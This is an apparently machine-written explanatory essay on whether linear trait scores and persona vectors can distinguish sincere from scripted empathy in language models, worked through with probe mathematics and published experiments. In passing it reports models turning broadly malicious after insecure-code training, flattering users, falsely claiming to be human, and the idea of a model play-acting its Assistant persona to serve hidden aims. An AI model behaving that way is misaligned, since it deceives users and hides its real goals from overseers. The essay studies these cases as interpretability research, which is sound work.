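# Can a single trait score tell sincere from performed behaviour in a language model?

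## What a trait score is, and what sincere and performed can mean for a model

A trait score is a single number that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity and treat as the strength of a trait, such as empathy, sycophancy or malice. Developers want such numbers because a model's character can shift in ways that its text doesn't make obvious. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* gives flattery and invented facts as examples of such shifts, and describes patterns of activity inside a model that control such traits.

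Suppose a user writes that her father died last week and that she can't face going back to work. A model answers her in two separate conversations, once with no special instruction and once with a hidden instruction to follow a caring script: name the feeling, tell her that it makes sense, and ask a gentle question. The two replies are nearly identical, and a researcher's empathy score is the same for both. The score therefore gives no support for calling the uninstructed reply sincere and the scripted one performed, though something else inside the model might. No experiment appears to have compared sincere and scripted empathy at matched scores, so the evidence has to come from related cases, such as genuine versus sycophantic agreement, and roles that a model plays with or without taking on their beliefs.

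### From text to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The numbers computed at each layer for each token are the model's activations.

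At every layer, attention also brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calculates that in Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 attention links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. In the example of the grieving user, the caring script comes earlier in the conversation, so it can influence the processing of every token in the scripted reply, even where the two replies use the same words.

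Researchers who study the insides of models work on the assumption that many properties of a text correspond to directions in the space of activations. The simplest way to find a direction for a trait is to average the activations on examples that show the trait, average them on examples that don't, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

This is the difference-of-means direction. Alternatively, researchers train a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, and the weights then serve as the direction. The projection of an activation vector $h$ onto the direction $v$ measures how far $h$ lies along it:

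$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Researchers usually compute a trait score by averaging the activations over a reply's tokens, which is called pooling, and then projecting the average onto the trait's direction. Beckmann and Butlin describe a typical case in Qwen 3 32B. Researchers averaged the layer-32 activations over each reply and projected the average onto a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. Over a conversation in which the user pressed the model to dwell on its own experience, the score drifted away from the assistant end.

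Researchers often judge a score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends on which examples the tester chose. An empathy score could have an AUROC of 1 for telling caring replies from cold ones, but only 0.5 for telling one kind of caring reply from another.

Two other techniques are common in the literature. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. In forced text, a researcher feeds a fixed text through the model and records the activations, whether or not the model would have written that text. This works because the same weights process the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a model re-reading its own transcript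 rebuilds essentially the activations it had when writing it. A surface match is a pair of responses that are the same, or equivalent to a reader, in wording and behaviour. A researcher can use forced text to create a perfect surface match by placing the same reply after two different instructions, but the model may never have produced that reply under one of them.

### Three measurable senses of "performed"

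When people call a colleague's sympathy a performance, they may mean that her job requires it, that she feels something else, or that she doesn't believe what she is telling them. Each of these possibilities needs a separate test in a language model.

A response can be performed because something requested it, such as an instruction or an assigned role. This sense is the easiest to measure because the experimenter writes the prompt. But Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, notes that a prompt can suggest a role without assigning one. In one study, researchers asked models which of two experiences had made them "more happy / less sad", which presupposes that a model can be happy or sad. Training is another source of requests. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary of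 a longer post, the company trains Claude to respond warmly. The uninstructed reply to the grieving user therefore also follows something like a script, stored in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

A request probably changes more than the wording of a reply. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a result in which a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary coding questions goes on to express malice in unrelated conversations. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad malice doesn't appear, although the code is essentially the same. So training on nearly identical outputs affects a model differently depending on whether the prompt asked for them. This result is about training, though, and doesn't show whether any trait score would reflect the difference in a single reply.

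A response can also be performed in the sense that it shows one state while the model represents the speaker as being in another. The state has to be the speaker's because a model that reads a message from a grieving user will also represent the user's grief. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, whose 2026 study Williams reviews, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses different directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's. The tender reply would count as performed if the activations represented its speaker as bored or irritated. Experiments on emotions that a character holds back rely on this sense.

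Finally, a response can contain claims that the model does not represent as true. For example, a model following a caring script might say "I lost my father too". Testing for this requires a truth probe that still works while the model plays a role, and experiments on belief under role-play show that probes can't be assumed to do so.

Behaviour can easily be performed in one of these senses and not in another. A model told to be gentle may write exactly what it would have written anyway, and say nothing that it represents as false. Marks and colleagues recount that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Their account mentions no request for a human character. It is harder to tell whether the claim contradicted anything the model represented as true, because their explanation is that the model was simulating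 the assistant as a literal human.

A model can also seem to accept a role more fully even when the request stays the same. In an experiment from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B took on a human profession when prompted. When asked whether it was a large language model, it said it was, and that it was also an engineer. After the researchers steered it away from its default assistant character, it denied being a language model. This evidence comes from the model's answers rather than its activations, so it only suggests that the model had come to treat the role as true.

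These tests concern what a model represents and how that shapes its output, and no combination of them settles whether the model feels anything. Williams calls a state "functional" if it has the causal role of pleasure or pain, whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. He argues that current evidence doesn't establish that language models have even states of this kind.

### Playing a character or realising one

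Even if a researcher showed that the scripted reply was a performance in every one of these senses, the question of who was performing would remain. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that observers describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play. They can then use everyday psychological words, including those for apparent deception, without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. In later work, Shanahan considers systems that play a distribution of characters at once. On this view, the uninstructed reply is also a performance, and it differs from the scripted one in the part being played.

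Marks and colleagues give one of the parts a model plays, the Assistant, a special standing. A model's first round of training teaches it to simulate many characters, and later training refines the Assistant. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author, and think it sensible to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and goals as readers speak of those of a character in a story. They leave open whether anything else in the system has goals. The model might have aims of its own and playact the Assistant to serve them, a picture known as the "masked shoggoth" after a monster in horror fiction. Or it might be like an operating system, which runs the simulation and has no aims. This matters a great deal for the grieving user, because a reply fully in character for the Assistant would be a front if the shoggoth picture is right, but about as sincere as anything the system could produce if the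 operating-system picture is right.

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, says that users are dealing with a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Chalmers ties the quasi-agent to the memory thread of a conversation. On this view, adding a caring script halfway through would leave the same quasi-agent in place, now working under an instruction.

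Beckmann and Butlin defend the possibility that minds, if models have them, belong to personas instead. They define a persona as a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across contexts, and distinguish it from a shallow role. In their example, a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed deeply into the character does not. If a persona has its own values in this way, one could hold that the model realises the character, with real states, rather than merely playing it.

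Williams leans towards the view that the model is playing a character. An actor whose character is injured keeps track of the character's pain and uses it to guide her performance, but she isn't in pain. She lacks what Williams calls "mineness", the fact that pains and pleasures belong to the one who has them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model used the same emotion directions for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters, and that directions active in Claude's ordinary voice were also active when a user asked it to play a sad character. Williams takes this as some evidence that unprompted emotional talk is no more real than prompted talk. An opponent could use the same finding to argue that prompted talk is just as real as unprompted talk. Williams also grants that human brains probably reuse some machinery for their own and other people's emotions, and that whatever marks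 an emotion as the model's own could lie outside these directions.

It is unclear how to interpret states that change with the character a model plays. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default assistant it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but when the model takes on an "evil" persona it responds strongly to phishing. The role-play view predicts this because a part comes with its own pretended wishes, but so does the realisation view, on which different characters have different wishes of their own. Williams tries to decide between the two views by looking at the mechanism. Personas in models seem to depend on a small set of explicit directions that switch whole repertoires of behaviour on and off, which looks to him more like someone keeping in mind the goal of playing a part than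 like a human personality. He calls the argument "far from demonstrative", and that seems right, because a switch could control a genuine disposition just as well as a pretended one. The measurable senses of "performed" can be studied without settling this question, because they concern how a response came about, whoever its states belong to.

### Felt and expressed empathy in people

People also show a wide gap between disposition and expression. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 participants in the United States to comfort an AI partner that described a hardship such as a lost job or a parent's death. Participants first filled in two questionnaires about their own empathy, then held three short text conversations. A language model scored their messages, adding points for encouraging the partner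 to say more, validating emotions and showing understanding, and deducting points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings.

Self-reported empathy on the questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in empathic writing (R², the share of variation explained, ranged from 0.000 to 0.004). Ratings that participants gave themselves straight after a conversation explained little more, at most 2.7%. About 87% of participants believed they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model's ratings matched theirs in 9% of cases.

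Expression, however, was easy to teach. Personalised feedback from an AI coach raised the overall score by 0.98 standard deviations, and two videos, each under a minute long, raised it by 0.55. The coaching was not meant to change what participants felt.

The study has limits that matter for the comparison with models. The participants were themselves acting as supporters at the experimenters' request, and they were supporting a machine rather than a friend. The study also measured "felt" empathy by what people wrote about themselves, so some of the missing relationship could come from poor self-knowledge. The scoring is probably not the problem, since independent human raters ranked the conversations much as the scoring model did (a correlation of 0.75).

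Self-report is an even worse measure for models. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) gave GPT-4o, now an old model, a test of inferring emotions from described situations. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for psychology students. On a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings, it scored 14, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 44. The low score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o has a cold disposition, because a model's questionnaire answers are also generated text, and training also shapes how a model describes itself.

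Caring replies can closely resemble each other without anyone contriving the match. When Kumar and colleagues had four models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter, the replies scored well and converged on similar phrasing and tactics. The distance in meaning between each message and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.18 to 0.20 for the models, compared with 0.35 to 0.38 for even the best-scoring tenth of human conversations.

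## Why equal scores cannot be told apart, and what the score leaves out

When caring replies are this similar, a researcher has to look at the activations to learn how a model produced them. A trait score keeps very little of the information in those activations. It is the projection described earlier, $s = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a direction and $h$ is an activation vector of $d$ numbers. If the length of $w$ isn't 1, only the score's units change.

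Two activations get the same score whenever the difference between them is at right angles to $w$. In three dimensions, all the points with a score of 5 form a flat sheet at right angles to $w$. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has $d = 4{,}096$ numbers per token at every layer, so its sheet has $d-1 = 4{,}095$ dimensions, and two activations on it can be any distance apart.

Suppose the uninstructed and the scripted reply to the grieving user both score 5. Any threshold puts both replies on the same side. Converting the score to a probability or feeding it to a large neural network can't separate them either, because a function returns the same output for the same input. The general principle is the data-processing inequality, which states that the output of a computation can't contain more information about something than its input did. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for deleting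 a concept from a model's activations, appeals to this principle.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that no probe in a given set responds to. For a single trait score, that is everything except one line. Each additional score recovers at most one dimension. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) proves a similar limit for classifiers that choose between several options. A linear probe that picks one of 11 positions in a text reads at most ten directions, out of at least 1,024, and changes in the remaining directions don't affect its predictions. Scoring the two replies for empathy, sycophancy and a dozen other traits would still leave more than 4,000 dimensions of Llama 3 8B unmeasured. Whether those dimensions hold any information about sincerity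 is an empirical question.

### Equal scores and overlapping scores

In practice, researchers usually compare groups of replies whose scores overlap, rather than two replies with exactly the same score. A single score can then still help tell whether a reply is sincere. Suppose that sincere and performed replies are equally common, and that 30% of sincere replies and 10% of performed ones score near 5. A reply that scores near 5 is then three times as likely to be sincere as performed. If the two percentages were equal, a score near 5 would not change the odds.

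Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give an example of scores that are informative even though they overlap. They took activations from a model that was reasoning step by step and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the same model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations led to the right answer and others didn't. Linear probes told the two kinds apart with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Given one activation of each kind, the probes therefore ranked them in the wrong order about one time in six for Llama and one in five for Qwen.

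*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a correct ranking in its AUROC, so if every sincere reply ties with every performed one, the AUROC is 0.5. Any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Sincere and performed replies can have the same average score even when their individual scores differ. Suppose three sincere replies all score 0, and three performed replies score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, but a random sincere reply scores higher than a random performed one two times in three. For this kind of reason, He and colleagues warn that equal group averages don't make every linear score uninformative.

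An overall AUROC near 0.5 can also hide a difference within subgroups. He et al. worked with numerical summaries of chest X-rays, from which they had removed the average difference between patients with and without a chest tube. An attacker looking at all the patients together was worse at guessing who had a tube than someone who knew only whether each patient had a collapsed lung. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the tube was still detectable. Similarly, the empathy scores of sincere and performed replies might match over a whole dataset but differ in conversations about bereavement.

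### How training can build in a tie

A tie between sincere and performed replies needn't be a coincidence. Suppose a researcher collects replies that raters call empathic and doesn't ask how the model came to write them. Half happen to be sincere and half performed. Take the average activation on neutral replies as the origin, and let $a$ and $b$ be the average displacements of the sincere and the performed replies from it. The difference-of-means direction for "empathy present" is then

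$$w = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

The gap between the average scores of the two kinds is

$$w \cdot (a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

The gap is zero whenever the two displacements have the same length, whatever the angle between them. The exception is when they are exactly opposite, because then $w$ is zero and there is no score.

For example, let $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (3, -1)$. Then $w = (3, 0)$, and both kinds of reply score 9 on average, or 3 if the researcher scales $w$ to length 1. The second coordinate is 1 for sincere replies and −1 for performed ones, so it separates them perfectly, but $w$ gives it a weight of zero because the averaging cancelled it.

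In this example the two kinds of reply share a large component, which one might reasonably call empathy, but the derivation doesn't require a shared component. If $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the displacements share no component, but $w = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ still gives each of them a score of ½. A high score for both kinds of reply is therefore weak evidence that they share an internal state, because the researcher may have created the common score by grouping them together.

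If the lengths differ, the kind with the longer displacement scores higher. With $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = (4, -1)$, the performed replies score 14 and the sincere ones 10.5. An emphatic instruction to be caring could plausibly push activations further than an ordinary conversation does, and the performed reply would then score as more empathic. The mix of examples also affects the scores. If nine tenths of the examples in the first case had been sincere, $w$ would have been $(3, 0.8)$, with scores of 9.8 for sincere replies and 8.2 for performed ones. These scores are all averages, and individual replies scatter around them, so the two distributions could differ in shape even if their averages were equal.

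Research on truth provides a measured case with the same structure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) fed models true and false statements, some affirmative ("The city of Bhopal is in India") and some negated. Two directions accounted for the results. Going from false to true moves the activation by $t_G + t_P$ in affirmative statements and by $t_G - t_P$ in negated ones. Averaging the two displacements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, the general truth direction. In Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

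Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction from affirmative statements alone had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated statements almost entirely backwards. Pooling both kinds raised the AUROC on negated statements to 0.954, even though the two separate truth directions pointed partly against each other, with a cosine of −0.415 (the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposite ones).

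The analogy with empathy is imperfect because a negated statement contains the word "not", which is an obvious reason for the model to process it differently, while two replies that match on the surface have no such marker. The truth experiments show that a pooled direction can average over two quite different displacements, but they are not evidence that sincere and performed replies differ in this way.

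### Different directions from the same replies

The derivation used a difference of means. A researcher who trained a linear probe on the same replies would usually get a different direction, because training adjusts the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained probe can separate the classes better when the line between their means isn't the best direction for doing so.

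The improvement often comes from cancelling noise. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is a reply's warmth plus its length (both in arbitrary units), and the second coordinate is the length alone. If warm and cold replies are equally long on average, the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. A probe does better with $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the length and leaves the warmth. The probe gives the second coordinate a large weight although it contains no information about warmth. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes the same effect in brain recordings, where decoders cancel noise by giving weight to sources that have no relevant signal.

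The choice of direction determines which replies tie. Take three replies:

| Reply | Activation | Score on the difference of means, $(1, 0)$ | Score on the trained probe, $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The difference of means gives replies A and B the same score, while the trained probe gives A and C the same score. A claim that two replies have "the same empathy score" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says how the direction was made.

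In real models the two directions can be far apart. Mehrafarin and Konstas examined 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models. For each probe they computed an activation pattern, the weights multiplied by the covariance of the activations, which shows how the activations vary with the probe's output. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the class means (median cosine 0.99). The weights were far from it, with median cosines of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees. The weights also depended more on the sample, and their direction changed noticeably when the researchers trained each probe on five overlapping sets of questions. The classes were activations that did or didn't lead to a right answer, so the angles for a trait such as empathy could differ.

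In theory, a property need not have a single direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that one vector can represent a property in the activations while a different vector reads it out. The two are the same if we also assume that all these vectors have length 1.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared two other ways of finding a direction for each of five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. One used the difference of means, and the other used the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, so scores based on them would be equal for quite different pairs of replies. The experiment was about steering, though, and steering with either direction had similar effects on the text. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude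 that behaviour can't identify one direction as the real one. That may be right, but the effects would also be similar if neither direction changed the text much.

### When no straight boundary works

In the examples so far, some linear score could have separated the two kinds of reply, even if it wasn't the one the researcher chose. In other arrangements, no linear score works. Suppose a reply is "performed" when the state it expresses differs from the speaker's represented state. Let the first coordinate be the represented state (1 for warm, −1 for irritated) and the second be the state the text expresses.

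| Represented state | Expressed state | Activation | Product of coordinates | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | warm | (1, 1) | 1 | sincere |
| irritated | irritated | (−1, −1) | 1 | sincere |
| warm | irritated | (1, −1) | −1 | performed |
| irritated | warm | (−1, 1) | −1 | performed |

The sincere and performed replies both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and doesn't define a direction. No other straight boundary can get all four replies right either. A linear probe outputs $w_1x + w_2y + c$ and classifies a reply as sincere if the result is positive. The outputs for the two sincere replies sum to $2c$, and so do the outputs for the two performed replies. Getting all four right would require the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A straight boundary can get at most three right, for example by classifying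 a reply as sincere when $x + y$ is greater than 1, whereas the product $xy$ can be used to classify all four correctly.

*LEACE* proves more generally that the classes have equal means if and only if no linear predictor does better than a constant guess under any convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training probes. A simple count of errors is not a convex loss, so a linear predictor can still get three of these four replies right when a constant guess gets two. But a probe trained on them in the usual way would learn to give all four the same output. He and colleagues point out that such a probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its training data by construction, even though a nonlinear probe might easily recover the label. Someone who used only the linear probe could wrongly conclude that the activations contained nothing about sincerity.

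The problem partly depends on which replies the researcher collects. In a surface match, all the replies express the same state. If they are all warm, only (1, 1) and (−1, 1) remain, and the first coordinate separates them. A probe trained on warm replies would fail badly on irritated ones, because among those the performed reply has the higher first coordinate. Similarly, the direction that Vicidomini took from affirmative statements reversed on negated ones.

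A model might also compute the product itself and store it along a third direction, in which case a linear probe on the full activations would work. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small artificial network, discusses earlier observations that language models often contain readable directions for whether two features differ. In the artificial network, reading such a combination took considerably larger weights than reading one of the original features. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, so a probe would tend to use a single original feature if that fitted the training examples equally well.

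If the model hasn't stored the product, the researcher needs a probe that can multiply. Lee and Kondor proved that, apart from the trivial case, the only families of simple probes that remain unchanged when the activations' coordinates change are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and the product of two projections is the simplest addition at degree 2. On a task that required checking token agreement, a probe with one such product beat a linear probe by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models.

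A complete degree-2 probe for Llama 3 8B has about 8.4 million coefficients, compared with 4,097 for a linear one. Even the linear probe has enough coefficients to fit arbitrary labels on a few hundred replies, so a good result on the training examples means little for either probe. A more complex probe makes it even harder to tell whether the model represented the distinction or the probe computed it.

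### The limit set by identical inputs

These examples all assumed that the two activations differ. With the same weights, the same full sequence of tokens and no intervention, they are identical, because a transformer computes its activations from the tokens by a fixed procedure. Chance enters only when the model samples the next token, which then becomes part of the sequence. Hardware can add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, but that noise is unrelated to how the response came about. So no probe, on any layer or on all of them together, can tell a sincere response from a performed one under these conditions.

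A person might say "I'm so sorry" sincerely on Monday and out of habit on Tuesday. A model given identical inputs on both days runs the same computation, so there is no hidden difference between its replies for a probe to find. Any label that fits the first reply, whether sincere or performed, also fits the second.

Any real difference must therefore come from the context, the weights or an intervention. In the example of the grieving user, it comes from the context, because the caring script precedes only one of the replies. The script has to be present when the researcher records the activations. If someone saves the two conversations without their hidden instructions and later feeds them through the model as forced text, identical replies will produce identical activations, and the difference the researcher meant to study will be lost.

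Differences in the weights become relevant when a researcher compares two models, such as one trained on caring scripts and one that wasn't. Lee and Kondor prove a partial limit on what this comparison can show. If two models give every possible next token the same score on every input, and some mild technical conditions hold, a reversible linear map turns the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. Any linear probe on one model's final layer therefore has an exact equivalent on the other's. A "sincere" model and a "performing" model that met these conditions would contain the same information at that layer. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers. It also requires far more than matching replies, because two models can write the same reply to one user and behave differently with the next.

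Interventions give the researcher the most control. When Mehrafarin and Konstas inserted an activation into a run, they kept the model and prompt fixed and always chose the most probable next token, so any change in the answer had to come from the inserted activation.

### Where a lost difference could lie

If the context made a difference inside the model but the empathy scores still came out equal, the first place to look for that difference is another direction in the same activations. A probe that can use all $d$ dimensions shows how much the single direction missed, and the amount varies widely. For common facts, Vicidomini found an AUROC of 0.938 for a single truth direction and 0.989 for a full linear probe. For a mixture of two very different datasets, the figures were 0.638 and 0.841. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared prompts that called for reasoning with prompts that called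 for recalling a fact. A single direction matched a full 1,024-dimensional probe to four decimal places, so the other 1,023 dimensions added nothing that a linear probe could use.

If a full linear probe also fails, the difference may lie in a curved arrangement like that of the four replies, which a product of projections could detect. It may also lie at another layer or token. Most trait scores use one layer, and pooling discards the order of the tokens, so a reply that begins warmly and ends coldly can get the same score as one that does the opposite. Even a small change in which token is read can affect the result. When Vicidomini read each statement at its last token, a full stop, the full probe beat the single direction by 0.094 on average. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word, and the gap shrank to 0.016, largely because the single direction was then detecting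 which word it was.

Finally, the difference may be missing from what the researcher recorded. If the only record of a reply is one averaged vector from one layer, no probe can recover what the averaging removed, and the researcher has to run the model again with the full context. Even that may not be enough, because a model could process the caring script while reading the prompt and then produce a reply whose tokens carry almost no trace of it.

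## How trait scores are built, and what the empathy score measures

Whether a trait score could separate the uninstructed reply to the grieving user from the scripted one depends on the examples used to compute its direction. Several groups now collect those examples with a procedure that Anthropic published in 2025. The procedure takes a description of a trait and produces a "persona vector", a difference-of-means direction for that trait. Anthropic tested the procedure mainly on malice, sycophancy and invented facts, in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

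### From a description to a direction

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used the procedure on empathy and seven other traits. They were building a tool that shows people who design a chatbot what character it is likely to have. For empathy, the steps were:

1. A language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). In one pair, the first prompt asks for "compassion and genuine care", and the second tells the model to dismiss the person's emotional state as irrelevant.
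2. Haiku wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama 3.2 3B, the model under study, answered every question under all ten prompts, which gave 400 replies.
4. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged from 0 to 100 how much empathy each reply showed. The researchers kept replies to the empathic prompts if they scored above 50, and replies to the opposite prompts if they scored below 50.
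5. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, averaged again within each group, and subtracted one group from the other. This gave a direction at every layer.
6. To choose a layer, they had Haiku write 25 new system prompts for each trait, five at each of five strengths. Layer 20 gave the scores that best followed the requested strengths across all the traits.
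7. To score a new chatbot, they projected the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto the direction.

Other groups vary the details. *Persona Matters* (2026) also discards incoherent replies, and compares averaging over the prompt, averaging over the reply, and reading only the last token of the prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reuses Anthropic's prompt template word for word, but uses the unfiltered replies if fewer than five on either side pass the judge, which happened only for the trait "evil". The "evil" direction may therefore partly reflect whether the model was told to be evil or good, regardless of how much its replies differed.

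Anthropic checks a finished vector by steering the model with it. For example, adding the sycophancy vector made the models flatter the user. Its researchers also wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how active the trait's vector was before the reply began. The vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination were each more active on prompts that led to replies showing that trait.

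An early warning like this is useful for monitoring, but it also means that a request can change a score before the model has done anything. This is also true of the test by Karny and colleagues. For empathy and four other traits, how strongly the prompt asked for the trait explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores, compared with only 34% for invented facts. These figures measure how well the score reflects what a prompt asks for, and don't directly measure how the chatbot then behaved. They are probably also a little high, because the researchers used the same kind of comparison to choose the layer. Shorter prompts also gave more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

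The researchers at Anthropic say it is unclear why a vector made from finished replies should predict later behaviour. They suspect that a persona is a hidden factor that persists over many tokens. Even if they are right, the same factor could be present both when a prompt requests a caring persona and when the model adopts one unprompted. The researchers also ask whether linear methods work less well for some traits than for others. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) recommends treating the vectors as a summary of the model's representations rather than a complete account of the mechanism.

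### Both sides of the contrast follow instructions

The procedure never compares sincere replies with performed ones. The model writes the positive examples under instructions to show the trait, so they are performed in the sense that they were requested. The word "genuine" in the empathic prompt doesn't change this, because it is part of the instruction. The model also writes the negative examples under instruction, and neither group includes its ordinary, uninstructed replies.

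This matters because subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. Let the first coordinate of an activation be warmth, and let the second be any trace left by following an instruction about how to behave. Suppose that warm replies on instruction average $(3, 1)$ and cold replies on instruction average $(-3, 1)$. Then

$$w = (3, 1) - (-3, 1) = (6, 0)$$

An uninstructed warm reply at $(3, 0)$ gets the same score as an instructed one at $(3, 1)$, because the trace of the instruction was present on both sides and so has a weight of zero. This tie arises without any sincere examples, whereas the tie in the derivation for pooled replies came from mixing sincere and performed ones.

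The cancellation is exact only if both instructions leave the same trace. If the warm instruction leaves a stronger trace and its replies average $(3, 2)$, the direction becomes $(6, 1)$. Instructed replies then score 20 and uninstructed ones 18, so the score separates them slightly but ranks the performed replies as more empathic. Nobody appears to have measured which case is closer to what happens with empathy.

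The sycophancy vector has the same limitation, although Anthropic describes sycophancy as "insincere flattery". The positive examples come from a model instructed to flatter, and a judge keeps those that read as flattering. The judge could also keep praise that the model would have given a good essay without the instruction. The vector may well track flattery, but the procedure doesn't test whether it tracks insincerity.

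*The Assistant Axis* comes closer to the missing comparison. Its researchers had each of three models play 275 roles, with five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions throughout. They also collected 1,200 default replies from each model, with either no system prompt or one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis is the average activation on the default replies minus the average over the roles that the model fully adopted. It contrasts ordinary behaviour with requested behaviour, but the two sets of replies also differ greatly in wording because the roles include ghosts, bards and pirates. A score on this axis could therefore reflect exotic style as easily as role-playing.

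The filter in that study also sorted replies by how fully the model had taken on a role. A reply counted as "fully role-playing" if the model didn't mention being an AI, and as "somewhat role-playing" if it still identified as one, so the role of a robot could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector. The judge based this distinction on the text, so it can't distinguish two caring replies that read alike.

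### The empathy-in-action probe

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) built an empathy direction from a narrower definition. It defines "empathy in action" as the willingness to turn away from an assigned goal to meet someone's need, even if that means making less progress on the goal. The definition comes with game scenarios in which the goal and the need conflict. In one, a player collecting coins sees someone being harassed.

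Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts for five scenarios. One text in each pair came from a system prompt for an assistant that "deeply values human wellbeing and emotional connection", and the other from a prompt for one that treats everything in the scenario as a variable to optimise. Cadile ran the texts through three smaller models: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin-Llama-3.1-8B, which its makers trained to drop its safety guardrails. For each model, Cadile used 35 pairs to compute a difference-of-means direction at each of five layers, and tested the directions on the other 15 pairs.

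At the best layer, the AUROC was 1.000 for Phi-3 and Qwen and 0.996 for Dolphin. With 15 texts on each side there are 225 pairs to compare, so Dolphin's score means one pair was ranked wrongly. These figures are slightly inflated because Cadile picked the best layers using the test results, but most other layers also did well. The lowest AUROC at any layer in any model was 0.791.

A high AUROC is less impressive if the two sets of texts are very different, as these may have been. Cadile compared the Phi-3 direction with 100 random ones. The random directions' AUROCs averaged 0.50, as expected, but their standard deviation was 0.24. For two sets of 15 texts with no real difference, it should be about 0.11. Many random directions therefore probably separated the two sets partly, which suggests that the texts differed in many ways.

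To test whether the direction was only detecting keywords, Cadile removed 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion" and "understanding", from the test texts, making about 13.5 replacements per pair. Phi-3's AUROC stayed at 1.0, so the direction doesn't depend on those words. But the test didn't remove words typical of the non-empathetic texts, such as "objective" and "efficiency", or control for tone, so a direction that responded to either would also have passed.

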